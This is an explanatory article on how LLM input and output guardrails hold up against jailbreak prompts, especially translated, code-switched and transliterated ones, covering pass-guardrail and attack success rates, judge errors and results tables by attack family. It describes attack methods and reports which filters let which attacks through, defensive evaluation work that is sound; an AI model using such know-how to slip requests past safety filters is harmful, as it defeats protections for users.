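# How well LLM input and output guardrails withstand jailbreak prompts, in English and across languages

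## What guardrails, jailbreak prompts and multilingual framing are

Large language models can write dangerous text, such as working instructions for a weapon or encouragement to self-harm. A guardrail is a filter between the model and its users. It checks the text going in, the text coming out, or both, and blocks what it classifies as harmful. A jailbreak prompt is a message written to get the forbidden answer anyway.

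Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* that most research on safety training has dealt with English. But the models learned many languages from web text, and machine translation is nearly free, so a filter that works well on English prompts may receive the same requests in Bengali, in Bengali spelled with Latin letters, or in a sentence that mixes two languages.

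### One request through a guarded system

A chat assistant can have guardrails on both its input and its output. The input guardrail receives the user's prompt first and scores how harmful it looks. If the score is too high, the system sends back a stock refusal, and the target model (the model the guardrail protects) never receives the prompt. Otherwise, the target model receives the prompt and either answers or declines. The output guardrail then scores that response, often with the prompt beside it, and the user sees the response or, if the score is too high, the stock refusal.

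In a survey and benchmark of jailbreak guardrails, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, write the condition for a successful attack in two parts. Call the prompt P and the response R. With an input guardrail, the attack succeeds when

$$\text{Assess}(P) = \text{allow} \;\wedge\; \text{Judge}(R) = \text{harmful}$$

where Assess is the guardrail's decision and the judge is the person or model that decides whether the response counts as harmful. With an output guardrail, Assess takes R in place of P. Both parts have to hold. A prompt that slips past the filter and then draws a refusal from the target model has gained the attacker nothing, which is why researchers report the share of attacks that pass the guardrail (the pass-guardrail rate, PGR) apart from the share that also draw a harmful response (the attack success rate, ASR).

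An output guardrail that needs the complete response can run only after the target model finishes, but some newer filters score the response while the model is still writing it. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) built one such filter, an "exchange classifier" that is in effect both an input and an output guardrail. It first scores the prompt alone, then scores the growing response in batches, each time together with the prompt.

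The refusal in the middle of the chain comes from the target model's training, not from a guardrail. Developers train the model to decline certain requests, usually by rewarding it for answers that people, or a model of people's preferences, rate as safe. A guardrail is separate from the model, so a developer can adjust or remove it without retraining the model. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes how the company trains its models to respond safely and adds input and output classifiers as further layers. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind call the outer layer monitoring and argue that it is needed because current training does not make refusal robust enough.

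In public discussion, "guardrails" usually refers to both a model's safety training and the separate filters on its input and output, and research papers use the word this way too. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) translates harmful English requests into other languages and describes the result as bypassing GPT-4's "safety filter" and "guardrail". The experiment recorded whether GPT-4 engaged with each request or refused it, and the paper attributes the result to safety training that generalises poorly to languages with little data. Elsewhere, the paper lists input and output filtering as an additional safeguard. The best-known multilingual experiments, by Yong and colleagues and by Deng and colleagues, did not include a separate guardrail, so they cannot establish how one would have scored the same prompts.

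### Kinds of guardrail

Keyword rules are the simplest guardrails. They search text for listed words or patterns and return match or no match. Anyone can inspect the list, and running it takes almost no computing power, but a rule misses whatever its author did not anticipate, as Wang and colleagues note. For example, a list of English words misses the same words translated into Swahili.

A small trained classifier learns from labelled examples instead. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* comes in versions with 22 million and 86 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It takes in up to 512 tokens (word pieces) at a time and labels them "benign" or "malicious" based on a score. Meta advises developers to split longer prompts into segments and scan each one. It trained the larger version on both English and non-English attacks, and expects developers who need only English to prefer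 the smaller one. Other classifiers return several labels at once. LeanGuard, a 395-million-parameter classifier that Na (2026) built for *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, judges whether the request is harmful, whether the response complies with it, and whether the response is harmful. None of these classifiers receives the safety policy itself. As OpenAI points out, they have to infer the policy from examples that people labelled under it, so changing the policy requires retraining.

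Guard models are larger. They are full language models that developers have trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) at Meta established this approach in *Llama Guard* by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on part of a set of 13,997 labelled prompts and responses. Their model reads an instruction to assess either the user or the assistant, a numbered list of harm categories with descriptions, the conversation, and the required output format. It returns "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, the codes of the violated categories. It assesses users and assistants separately because asking for something is different from supplying it. In the paper's example, a user asks a harmless question about how to buy a tiger, and the assistant gives a harmful answer by suggesting that the user steal one from a zoo.

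Later guard models have varied this design. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guard model with a third label, "controversial", for content that some applications would allow and others would not. The model covers 119 languages and dialects, and one version labels the response token by token as the target model writes it.

Some guard models write out their reasoning before they give a label. In *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained such a model on 127,000 examples containing 460,000 reasoning steps. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes the content to classify and a policy, which the developer supplies and can edit at any time, and returns a decision with its reasoning. Generating the extra text takes time and computing power. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better, and internally it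 runs small, fast classifiers first to select content for the reasoning model. The written reasoning may not determine the verdict. When Na had a reasoning guard regenerate its reasoning, the majority verdict changed on only about 5 percent of inputs, which suggests that the label was in effect fixed beforehand.

A probe is a very small classifier, sometimes just a weighted sum, that scores a prompt using the target model's activations rather than the text. Activations are the long lists of numbers that a language model computes at every token as it processes a prompt. Because the target model computes them anyway, a probe adds almost no computation, but only someone with access to the model's internals can run one. Kramár and colleagues report that Google has deployed probes in Gemini against misuse for cyberattacks. A separate guard model may handle a language such as Swahili worse than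 the target model does, whereas a probe relies on the target model's own representation of the prompt.

### From a score to a decision

Apart from keyword rules, most of these filters give a text x a score s(x) between 0 and 1 and block it when s(x) > τ, a threshold that someone has to choose. In Llama Guard, the score comes from the probability that the model gives to its first output word, "safe" or "unsafe". For classifiers that score each harm category separately, Inan and colleagues use the highest category score.

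Lowering τ blocks more of the harmful prompts but also more of the harmless ones. A hypothetical test of 1,000 prompts shows how researchers measure both effects.

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless prompts | 18 | 882 | 900 |

Recall is the share of harmful prompts that the guardrail blocks: 80 of 100, or 80 percent. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless prompts that it blocks: 18 of 900, or 2 percent. Precision is the share of blocked prompts that really were harmful, here 80 of 98, about 82 percent. F1 combines precision and recall in a single figure, their harmonic mean:

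$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} \approx 0.81$$

Papers on guard models mostly report F1, which is convenient for ranking guardrails on one test set. But F1 is a poor guide to how a guardrail would behave in use, because it depends on the proportion of prompts that are harmful. If the same guardrail, at the same threshold, screened 100,000 prompts of which 100 were harmful, its recall would still be 80 percent and its FPR 2 percent, but it would block 1,998 harmless prompts along with 80 harmful ones. Precision would fall below 4 percent and F1 to about 0.07.

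Developers who run guardrails on live traffic therefore tend to choose an acceptable false positive rate (FPR) first. Cunningham and colleagues set their thresholds so that the classifier would refuse 0.1 percent of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Na recommends comparing guardrails by their recall at a fixed, low FPR, but notes that moving the threshold gives little control when a guard's scores cluster near 0 and 1. Qwen3Guard's third label, "controversial", acts as a coarse threshold, because strict mode counts it as unsafe and loose mode counts it as safe. Neither mode is better on every test set. Switching from strict to loose raises the largest model's F1 on English prompts from 68.9 to 82.8 on one public test set, but lowers it from 91.4 to 76.0 on another, whose labels define harm differently.

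A threshold τ tuned on English may not work as well in other languages. If harmful requests score lower in Thai than in English, recall is lower in Thai at the same τ, and if harmless requests score higher, Thai speakers get more wrongful refusals.

### Jailbreak prompts

Yong and colleagues define jailbreaking as getting around an AI system's safety mechanisms to generate harmful responses. They trace the term to the removal of a manufacturer's software restrictions from a device. Meta distinguishes jailbreaking from prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions contained in untrusted input, such as a web page.

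Yong and colleagues use "jailbreak prompt" only for text that someone crafts and adds to a request, so they describe plain translation as an attack that succeeds without one. A wider definition is more practical for studying guardrails: any prompt written to obtain an answer that the system should refuse, whether the writer adds a fictional story, disguises the key words or only changes the language. Deng and colleagues separate an "intentional" scenario from an "unintentional" one, in which people ask something harmful in their own language without trying to evade a filter. An input guardrail may receive exactly the same text in both cases, so intent can be hard to determine.

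### Forms of multilingual framing

Full translation puts the entire prompt into another language. It is the usual form in benchmarks and the easiest to produce.

Mixed-language prompts, also called code-switching, use two or more languages in one message. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) pairs each harmful prompt with a harmless twin and translates only the words that differ, leaving the rest in English. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) divides a prompt into the request, the operation and an English frame. In "Write a short guide that explains how to prune roses", the request is "Write a short guide" and the operation is "prune roses". Translating either one gives a prompt with the same two languages and one translated piece, but only translating the operation hides the subject matter from an English-only filter. The pieces differ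 in length, so the amount of foreign text also changes. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) describes an earlier attack that mixes whole questions, placing a harmful question in one language among harmless questions in others.

A foreign-language request under an English instruction is a special case of mixing. In their intentional scenario, Deng and colleagues joined a harmful request in another language to a known English jailbreak text that tells the model to play a role without scruples. Such a prompt both adds the jailbreak text and changes the language of the request, so only a comparison with the same jailbreak text and an English request can separate the two effects.

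Changing the script means writing the same language in different letters. Ifebi and colleagues translate a prompt and then respell it by sound, for instance writing Korean or Arabic in Latin letters. Their benchmark also includes "translationese", text that has been translated into the target language, back into English and into the target language again, and so carries the marks of machine translation. Many people respell words this way in ordinary writing. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) describes users who move freely between Bangla script, Bangla in Latin letters, Bangla mixed with English, informal spellings and dialect. *BanglaShield* (2026) found that classification differs between the two scripts, so testing a guardrail only on Bangla script does not fully test it in Bangla.

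### Resource tiers and the MultiJail test set

Researchers classify languages by how much training text is available. Deng and colleagues use each language's share of Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages that supplies much of the training text for language models. They call a language high-resource if its share is above 1 percent, medium-resource if it is 0.1 to 1 percent, and low-resource if it is below 0.1 percent. Their MultiJail test set contains 315 harmful prompts, each in ten languages: English, three high-resource languages (Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese), three medium-resource (Arabic, Korean, Thai) and three low-resource (Bengali, Swahili, Javanese). Native speakers translated the prompts.

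Other papers classify languages differently. Yong and colleagues, who follow an existing classification of languages by available data, place Bengali and Arabic one tier higher, as mid-resource and high-resource respectively. Ifebi and colleagues use four tiers and put Swahili and Hindi in the third, whereas Yong and colleagues count Hindi as high-resource. Averages for "low-resource languages" in two papers may therefore cover different languages.

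The tiers also have little to do with numbers of speakers. Bengali, a low-resource language, has about 285 million native speakers, according to a figure cited by Deng and colleagues. The tiers don't reflect how much safety data a particular guardrail has had in a language, either. Korean is medium-resource by the Common Crawl measure, but it makes up 9.9 percent of the training data for Qwen3Guard's main version, more than three times the share of German, a high-resource language. All the languages outside the thirteen largest together make up 5.6 percent.

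## How attack success is measured when a guardrail is in the way

The pass-guardrail rate (PGR) is the share of attacks that a guardrail lets through. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share that get through and also elicit a harmful response from the model. The same guardrail can look strong on one measure and weak on the other.

### Pass-guardrail rate and attack success rate

Suppose that a researcher sends n attack prompts to a system with an input guardrail. For prompt i, let aᵢ be 1 if the guardrail allows the prompt and 0 if it blocks it. Let hᵢ be 1 if the judge finds the target model's response harmful and 0 otherwise. For a blocked prompt, hᵢ refers to the response that the target model would have given without the guardrail. Then

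$$\text{PGR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i \qquad\qquad \text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i h_i$$

Both rates have all n attacks in the denominator, including the blocked ones. Dividing ASR by PGR leaves the share of passed prompts that drew a harmful response, so

$$\text{ASR} = \text{PGR} \times P(\text{harmful response} \mid \text{prompt passed})$$

The second factor depends largely on the target model. A low ASR may come from a strict filter or from a target model that refuses most of what reaches it, and the ASR alone does not show which.

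The ASR without any guardrail, ASR₀, is the average of hᵢ over all n prompts. Subtracting the guarded rate from it gives

$$\text{ASR}_0 - \text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (1-a_i)\,h_i$$

This is the share of attacks that the guardrail blocks but the target model would have answered harmfully. Only these blocks lower the ASR. If the guardrail blocks a prompt that the target model would have refused anyway, the PGR falls but the ASR does not change. The ASR therefore cannot exceed either the PGR or ASR₀, as long as the prompts and responses are the same with and without the guardrail. They are not the same when an attacker rewrites the prompt after each block. In a few of Wang and colleagues' tests with such attackers, the guarded ASR was slightly higher than the unguarded one.

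### The same Bengali prompts through different filters

Wang and colleagues compared nine guardrails in thirteen configurations, running three of the guard models on both inputs and outputs. The target models were Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Vicuna-13B, both small and, by late 2026, old. Nine attacks supplied the harmful prompts:

- 1,000 jailbreak prompts that people had written and circulated
- two methods that optimise the wording of a prompt automatically
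- two methods in which a second language model writes or varies the prompts
- one method that splits a request into harmless-looking parts
- the 315 Bengali prompts of MultiJail
- two methods that spread the request over several turns of conversation

GPT-4o scored each response from 1 to 5, given the harmful objective, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. The researchers measured false positives on 805 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmless prompts that look toxic.

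The Bengali prompts are fixed, so every filter received the same text. This makes them useful for showing how PGR and ASR differ. The counts below are the published rates multiplied by 315.

| Input guardrail | Prompts passed | PGR | Harmful responses, Llama-3-8B | Harmful responses, Vicuna-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 14 (ASR 0.044) | 80 (0.254) |
| Prompt Guard | 315 | 1.000 | 14 (0.044) | 80 (0.254) |
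| Llama Guard | 300 | 0.952 | 14 (0.044) | 79 (0.251) |
| WildGuard | 251 | 0.797 | 14 (0.044) | 59 (0.187) |
| GuardReasoner | 110 | 0.349 | 9 (0.029) | 18 (0.057) |

Prompt Guard, here the first version of Meta's small classifier, let every Bengali prompt through, so by PGR it is useless on this test. By ASR, the Llama-3 system it guards looks fairly safe, with harmful answers to 4.4 percent of the attacks, but Prompt Guard contributed nothing to that result. Llama-3 refused each of the other 301 prompts or gave an answer that scored below 5. A confused or vague answer in Bengali would count as a failed attack, just as a refusal would.

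WildGuard, an openly available guard model, blocked 64 prompts, but the attack success rate did not change because Llama-3 would not have answered any of them harmfully. GuardReasoner blocked 205 prompts and prevented five of 14 harmful responses, while blocking 205 at random would have prevented about nine. Perhaps the harmful Bengali requests that Llama-3 fails to detect are also hard for the guard model to detect, but 14 responses are too few to establish this.

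Changing the target model from Llama-3 to Vicuna-13B did not change how many prompts each of the four filters blocked, because they read only the prompt, but it greatly changed their effect on ASR. Vicuna answered 80 of the prompts harmfully when unguarded, and GuardReasoner prevented 62 of those answers (78 percent), compared with 36 percent for Llama-3. The PGR of a filter that reads only the prompt therefore carries over to other target models if the prompts stay the same, while an ASR applies only to one combination of filter and target model.

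These counts are also small enough for chance to matter. A rate of 14 in 315 has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 2.7 to 7.3 percent. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) argues that small test sets are one of several sources of noise that can make it impossible to compare attacks and defences fairly.

### Why input and output PGR are not comparable

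For the guard models that ran on outputs, the published PGR and ASR are identical in every test. For example, GuardReasoner on outputs has a Bengali PGR and ASR of 0.022 with Llama-3. The two match because Wang and colleagues count an attack as passing an output guardrail when the guardrail fails to detect harmful content in the response. If the target model refuses, the response contains no harmful content to detect, so the refusal never counts as a pass even though the guardrail lets it through.

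An output guardrail's PGR therefore starts from the unguarded ASR. With Llama-3, one that blocked nothing would have a Bengali PGR of 0.044, which looks far better than GuardReasoner's 0.349 on inputs. Wang and colleagues still rank input and output filters together by PGR, and put an output filter first. A fairer measure for output guardrails is the share of harmful responses they block. With Llama-3 and the Bengali prompts, GuardReasoner blocked seven of the 14 harmful responses, WildGuard three and Llama Guard one.

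### ASR over the prompts that passed

Some studies calculate ASR after filtering using only the prompts that pass the guardrail. This is the second factor of the decomposition, and it can rise even as the system becomes safer.

A test of an input filter for translated prompts shows how far apart the two can be. Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, sent 500 harmful prompts, machine-translated into Russian, to the target model Qwen3-4B. Without the filter, 214 of them drew harmful responses, an ASR of 42.8 percent. With the filter, five did. The published ASR for the filtered system is 62.5 percent, because only eight prompts passed and five is 62.5 percent of eight. Over all 500 attacks the ASR is 1 percent:

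$$\underbrace{\frac{8}{500}}_{\text{PGR}} \times \underbrace{\frac{5}{8}}_{\text{harmful, given passed}} = \frac{5}{500}$$

Alanova and colleagues point out this effect and recommend looking at the fall in the number of successful attacks. A reader who saw only the two percentages would conclude that the filter had made Qwen3-4B more dangerous. The effect is milder in the Bengali counts, where Llama-3 answered 4.4 percent of all prompts harmfully, but 8.2 percent of those that GuardReasoner let through.

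### When two attack success rates can be compared

Even when two studies use the same denominator, their ASRs may measure different things. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an ASR as an estimate, like the survival rate in a clinical trial. Researchers compare survival rates to learn about future patients, not only those in the trial. If one group's rate covered two years and the other's three, the comparison would be invalid however many patients took part. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues find that the equivalent mistake is common in jailbreak research.

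Two attack success rates (ASRs) can be soundly compared only if they estimate comparable quantities and each estimate is accurate. In practice, this requires the same threat model, the same rule for combining attempts, and a judge whose errors do not favour one side.

Chouldechova and colleagues define a threat model as a specification of what counts as success, which harmful requests the attacker is likely to make, and the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's resources and information. For a guarded system, those conditions include whether the attacker learns that the guardrail blocked a prompt and can then try again. An attack success rate (ASR) from a fixed list of translated prompts is not comparable to one from an attacker who revises each prompt, so a lower ASR on the fixed list does not mean the guardrail is better.

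The test prompts also have to represent the threat. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts that an earlier study had used to test for forbidden political activity. They judged that answering one would clearly break the provider's policy, answering seven would be borderline, and answering two would be clearly acceptable. Several only asked whether the model *could* do something. Such prompts also distort guardrail tests, because a filter gets a worse PGR for rightly allowing a harmless request. Poor translation can cause the same problem, since the translated prompt may no longer ask for anything harmful.

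The rule for combining attempts can change an attack success rate (ASR) more than the choice of attack does. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a study that reported an ASR of 89 percent for one attack and 31 percent for a rival on the same target model. For the first attack, a request counted as a success if the best of 392 responses was harmful. The rival was allowed only one response per request. The study concluded that the first attack was more effective, but that doesn't follow from ASRs measured in different ways.

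### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p = 0.01, the attack success rate (ASR) is 1 percent when each request gets one attempt and about 63 percent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) when each gets K = 100.

Chouldechova and colleagues tested how often simply repeating a request produces a harmful response. They took 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier comparison of jailbreaks, left the wording unchanged, and collected 50 responses to each from Llama 2 7B Chat. For 83 percent of the requests, at least one response was judged harmful. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in the earlier comparison had reached 88 percent on that model, also with about 50 tries per request. The two studies used different judges, so the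 percentages are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that much of the success attributed to clever prompting came from repeated tries.

An input guardrail changes this calculation. Most give the same verdict whenever they receive the same text, so sending a blocked prompt again gains the attacker nothing. A prompt that passes gets a new response each time. If qᵢ is the probability that one response to prompt i is harmful, the success rate after K identical attempts is

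$$\text{ASR}@K = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\left[1-(1-q_i)^K\right]$$

As K grows, this rises towards the share of prompts that pass the guardrail and have any chance of drawing a harmful response, so it can never exceed the PGR. If an attacker keeps resending the same Bengali prompts to Llama-3, the upper limit on ASR is 100 percent behind Prompt Guard, 80 percent behind WildGuard and 35 percent behind GuardReasoner, although the single-attempt ASRs are 4.4, 4.4 and 2.9 percent. How close each system would come to its limit depends on how many of the qᵢ are zero, which can't be determined from single attempts. PGR is therefore more informative than the Bengali column suggested when the attacker keeps resending prompts. The limit no longer applies once the attacker starts rewording the prompt, because each new wording gives the filter another chance to make a mistake.

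The 63 percent figure also holds only if every request is equally likely to succeed. Hypothetical sets of requests with the same average success rate of 1 percent per attempt can give very different results after 100 attempts per request. If every request has a 1 percent chance per attempt, 63 percent succeed at least once. If half have a 2 percent chance and the rest none, 43 percent do. If one request in a hundred always succeeds and the others never do, 1 percent do.

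Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model this variation with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for probabilities between 0 and 1. For a large number of attempts N, the share of requests that still have not succeeded then shrinks in proportion to N raised to the power −α. The parameter α is small when many requests have a success probability close to zero. Given the ASR after n attempts, the ASR after N is approximately

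$$\text{ASR}@N \approx 1-(1-\text{ASR}@n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

For example, if 60 percent of requests succeed within 100 attempts and α is 0.4, about 84 percent should succeed within 1,000. Using 100 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues predicted the ASR after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. Each fitted α applies only to one set of requests, one attack, one target model and one judge, so a curve fitted to English prompts can't reliably predict results for the same prompts in Swahili.

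Rankings can also change with the number of attempts. Feng and colleagues found that one attack on GPT-4.1-mini had a lower ASR than another on the first attempt but a higher ASR by the fifteenth.

### Errors by the judge

Judges are usually language models, since people cannot read thousands of responses cheaply. Let t be the share of harmful responses that the judge correctly marks as harmful, and f the share of harmless responses that it wrongly marks as harmful. If the true success rate is α (unrelated to the α of the Beta distribution), Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected ASR is

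$$t\,\alpha + f\,(1-\alpha)$$

In their example, two systems have the same true success rate of 50 percent, and the judge is right about 80 percent of the responses from each. But the expected ASR is 60 percent for the first system, where t = 0.90 and f = 0.30, and 46 percent for the second, where t = 0.76 and f = 0.16. Knowing the judge's overall accuracy is therefore not enough to make the comparison fair.

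In a guarded system the judge can make false alarms only on responses to prompts that passed, because the rest received a stock refusal. The expected ASR with an input guardrail becomes

$$t\,\alpha + f\,(\text{PGR}-\alpha)$$

where α is now the true success rate with the guardrail in place. This can make a filter look useful when it has done nothing. Suppose that the true success rate is 4 percent, the judge recognises 90 percent of harmful responses, and it wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless ones. Without a guardrail, the expected ASR is 8.4 percent. Now add a filter that blocks 65 percent of the prompts, all of them ones that the target model would have refused. The true rate is still 4 percent, but the expected ASR falls to about 5.2 percent because the judge has fewer harmless responses to get wrong.

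Repeated attempts also increase false alarms. If a judge wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless responses, independently each time, 63 percent of requests that get 100 harmless responses will have at least one wrongly counted as a successful attack.

The choice of judge can reverse which of two models looks safer. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which an attack had an ASR of 24 percent on Claude Haiku and 40 percent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge. Under a ChatGPT judge, the same attack had an ASR of 64 percent on Haiku and 36 percent on Sonnet.

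A judge can also miss harmful responses, which hides successful attacks. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) reports that changing responses slightly, without changing how harmful they are, can raise the share of harmful responses a judge misses by as much as 24 percentage points. Attacks aimed at the judge made one classify every response as safe. This matters particularly for output guardrails, because a similar judge may miss the same harmful responses as the guardrail. If the same model did both jobs with the same instructions and threshold, the measured ASR would always be zero, even if harmful responses reached the user. This could happen in practice, since researchers use Llama Guard in both roles.

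Checking a judge once, on ordinary responses, does not show how well it will perform in a jailbreak test. Target models write in different styles, and attacks distort their output. Using 6,642 human-verified labels, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) concludes that the usual validation does not account for target models, attacks or types of request that differ from those the judge was validated on.

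Testing in other languages moves even further from the conditions under which most judges have been validated. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys 650 computational linguistics papers that mention LLM judges. Of these, 33 used one to evaluate text in a multilingual or low-resource setting, and only four of those dealt with safety or toxicity. Most studies relied on a single judge. The survey found that judges are less consistent in low-resource languages and often overestimate performance there, and that researchers tend to trust them without enough human checking. If a judge misses harmful answers in Bengali more often than in English, a system tested in Bengali will appear safer than it is. Translating the responses into English for the judge does not remove the problem, because the translation may lose the harmful detail.

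### Responses that the judge will not grade

A safety-trained judge model may refuse to assess a harmful response. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026), the judge refused to assess 240 of 8,003 responses from a test of guardrails and other safeguards. A second judge from another developer assessed all 240 and found 167 harmful.

Counting the first judge's refusals to grade as failed attacks would have biased the results, because they came mostly from attacks that had worked. Under the study's strongest attack, the unguarded target model had an ASR of 74 percent with the second judge's verdicts included. The ASR would have been 66 percent if every ungraded response had counted as harmless, and 75 percent if every one had counted as harmful. The system with a guard model had an ASR of 3 percent and no ungraded responses, because the guard model blocked nearly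 everything first. Counting ungraded responses as harmless would have reduced the guard model's measured benefit from 71 percentage points to 63.

Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested the first judge's consistency. When they sent it the same text twice, it changed its verdict on whether the response was harmful in 4.7 percent of cases, even with its randomness set to the minimum. The two judges agreed with each other less often, on 78 to 87 percent of responses in samples that the first judge had graded, and some of that agreement would be expected by chance.

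One of the study's authors then labelled 618 responses without seeing the judges' verdicts. The judges had labelled 402 of them harmful, while the author labelled 494 harmful. Against the author's labels, the judges had a precision of 85 percent and a recall of 69 percent. The sample deliberately included many difficult responses, so errors across the whole study were probably rarer. Replacing the judges' labels with the author's raised the ASR by no more than 6 points for any safeguard. Errors of that size are too small to explain the gap between 3 and 74 percent, but they could easily reverse the order of two filters a few points apart.

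### Getting recall from F1

Many tests of guard models in different languages report neither PGR nor ASR, only F1. If every prompt in the test set is harmful, F1 can still give the PGR. A filter cannot block a harmless prompt when there are none, so its precision is 1 as long as it blocks anything. Writing R for recall, the formula for F1 becomes

$$F_1=\frac{2R}{1+R}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad R=\frac{F_1}{2-F_1}$$

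For an input guardrail, the PGR on the same set is 1 − R.

| F1 on an all-harmful set | Recall | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 33% | 67% |
| 0.80 | 67% | 33% |
| 0.90 | 82% | 18% |
| 0.95 | 90% | 10% |

F1 makes the filter look better than it is throughout this range. GuardReasoner's F1 of 0.79 on the Bengali prompts sounds respectable, but it corresponds to a PGR of 0.349, meaning that the filter let through more than a third of the attacks.

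The conversion from F1 to recall works only for the harmful class's F1, and only for one language at a time. Converting an average F1 over several languages does not give their average recall. For example, if recall is 20 percent in one language and 100 percent in another, the F1 scores are 0.33 and 1.00, which average 0.67. Converting that average gives a recall of 50 percent, but the true average is 60 percent. If the test set also contains harmless prompts, precision can fall below 1, and then the formula no longer holds.

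### What a report of guardrail robustness must state

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that studies define what they are measuring, check that the test prompts are really harmful, and report the judge's errors separately for each target model and attack. A test of guardrails across languages needs those things and some others:

- The threat model, including whether the attacker sees the guardrail's decisions and how many attempts each request gets.
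- The versions of the guardrail and target model, and the threshold in each language.
- For input guardrails, the number of prompts in each of four groups: passed or blocked, and harmful or harmless response. Filling in the blocked groups means running the target model on the blocked prompts too.
- For output guardrails, the number of harmful responses before filtering and the number left afterwards.
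- The judge's error rates in each language, measured against people who speak it, and the number of responses that it would not grade.
- The FPR in each language, on both ordinary prompts and harmless ones that resemble attacks.

Studies often omit the false positive rate for each language. Wang and colleagues measured false positives only on two English sets, so it is unclear whether GuardReasoner blocked 205 Bengali prompts because it detected harm in them or because it blocks much Bengali text regardless of content.

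Leaving out the false positive rate (FPR) can change the conclusion of a comparison between languages. Alanova and colleagues tested a codebook filter that scores prompts by their similarity to known English attacks. Both harmful and harmless prompts scored lower in machine-translated Arabic than in English. On one benchmark, the filter blocked 98 percent of harmful prompts in English and 70 percent in Arabic, but it also blocked 80 percent of harmless prompts in English and 29 percent in Arabic. When the researchers set a separate threshold for each language, 0.79 for English and 0.73 for Arabic, to hold the FPR between 1 and 2 percent, the filter blocked 27 percent of harmful prompts in English and 24 percent in Arabic. The gap between the languages shrank from 28 points to about four, but the filter missed most harmful prompts in both.

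## How jailbreak prompts get past input guardrails

An input guardrail has to predict from the prompt alone whether the target model's response would be harmful, and a jailbreak prompt gets through when that prediction is wrong.

### Why a harmful prompt can look safe to the filter

Most filters are much smaller than the models they protect. The first version of Prompt Guard has 86 million parameters, about a hundredth as many as Llama-3-8B. The larger model may be able to decode an encoded request, or find the request hidden in a long story, when the smaller one recognises only patterns in the wording. The filter's training data is also narrower, because its labelled examples include only attacks its developers had collected before training it, while the target model was trained on a wide range of web text.

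Many filters also score one message at a time, so they cannot detect a harmful request that builds up over several messages. A threshold set high to keep false alarms rare lets through harmful prompts that score just below it.

A guard that checked the response as well as the prompt would make fewer of these mistakes, but it could run only after the target model had generated that response. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) tests a compromise in which small "draft" models answer the prompt first and the guard checks their responses along with the prompt. Compared with a guard that checked only the prompt, this lowered the average failure rate by 32 percent in one version and 29 percent in another. The first version lowered the failure rate by 57 percent against prompts with an added string of odd tokens, but by only about 8 percent against prompts with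 added text that reads as ordinary prose. The lack of a response to check therefore explains some failures much better than others.

### Results by attack family

Wang and colleagues tested thirteen guardrail configurations, seven of which check only the prompt. One is a perplexity filter, which blocks text to which a language model assigns low probability. Two are versions of SelfDefend, which gives the prompt to a second language model. The "direct" version instructs that model to identify the harmful part of the prompt, while the "intent" version instructs it to summarize what the user wants before giving a verdict. The other four are Prompt Guard and three guard models.

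The table gives the percentage of English attack prompts that each filter let through when the target model was Llama-3-8B. The templates are jailbreak texts people shared online. LLM-Fuzzer varies such templates automatically, AutoDAN adds optimised text that still reads as prose, and TAP has a language model write new framing for each request. GCG adds an optimised string of tokens, and DrAttack divides the request into harmless-looking parts. ActorAttack and X-Teaming spread the request over several turns.

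| Input guardrail | Templates | LLM-Fuzzer | AutoDAN | TAP | GCG | DrAttack | ActorAttack | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 62 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama Guard | 56 | 68 | 48 | 46 | 39 | 84 | 97 | 100 |
| Prompt Guard | 0 | 0 | 42 | 94 | 8 | 94 | 99.5 | 100 |
| SelfDefend (direct) | 27 | 14 | 12 | 18 | 8 | 59 | 70 | 99 |
| SelfDefend (intent) | 29 | 13 | 13 | 18 | 7 | 13 | 77 | 97 |
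| WildGuard | 3 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 50 | 76 | 98 |
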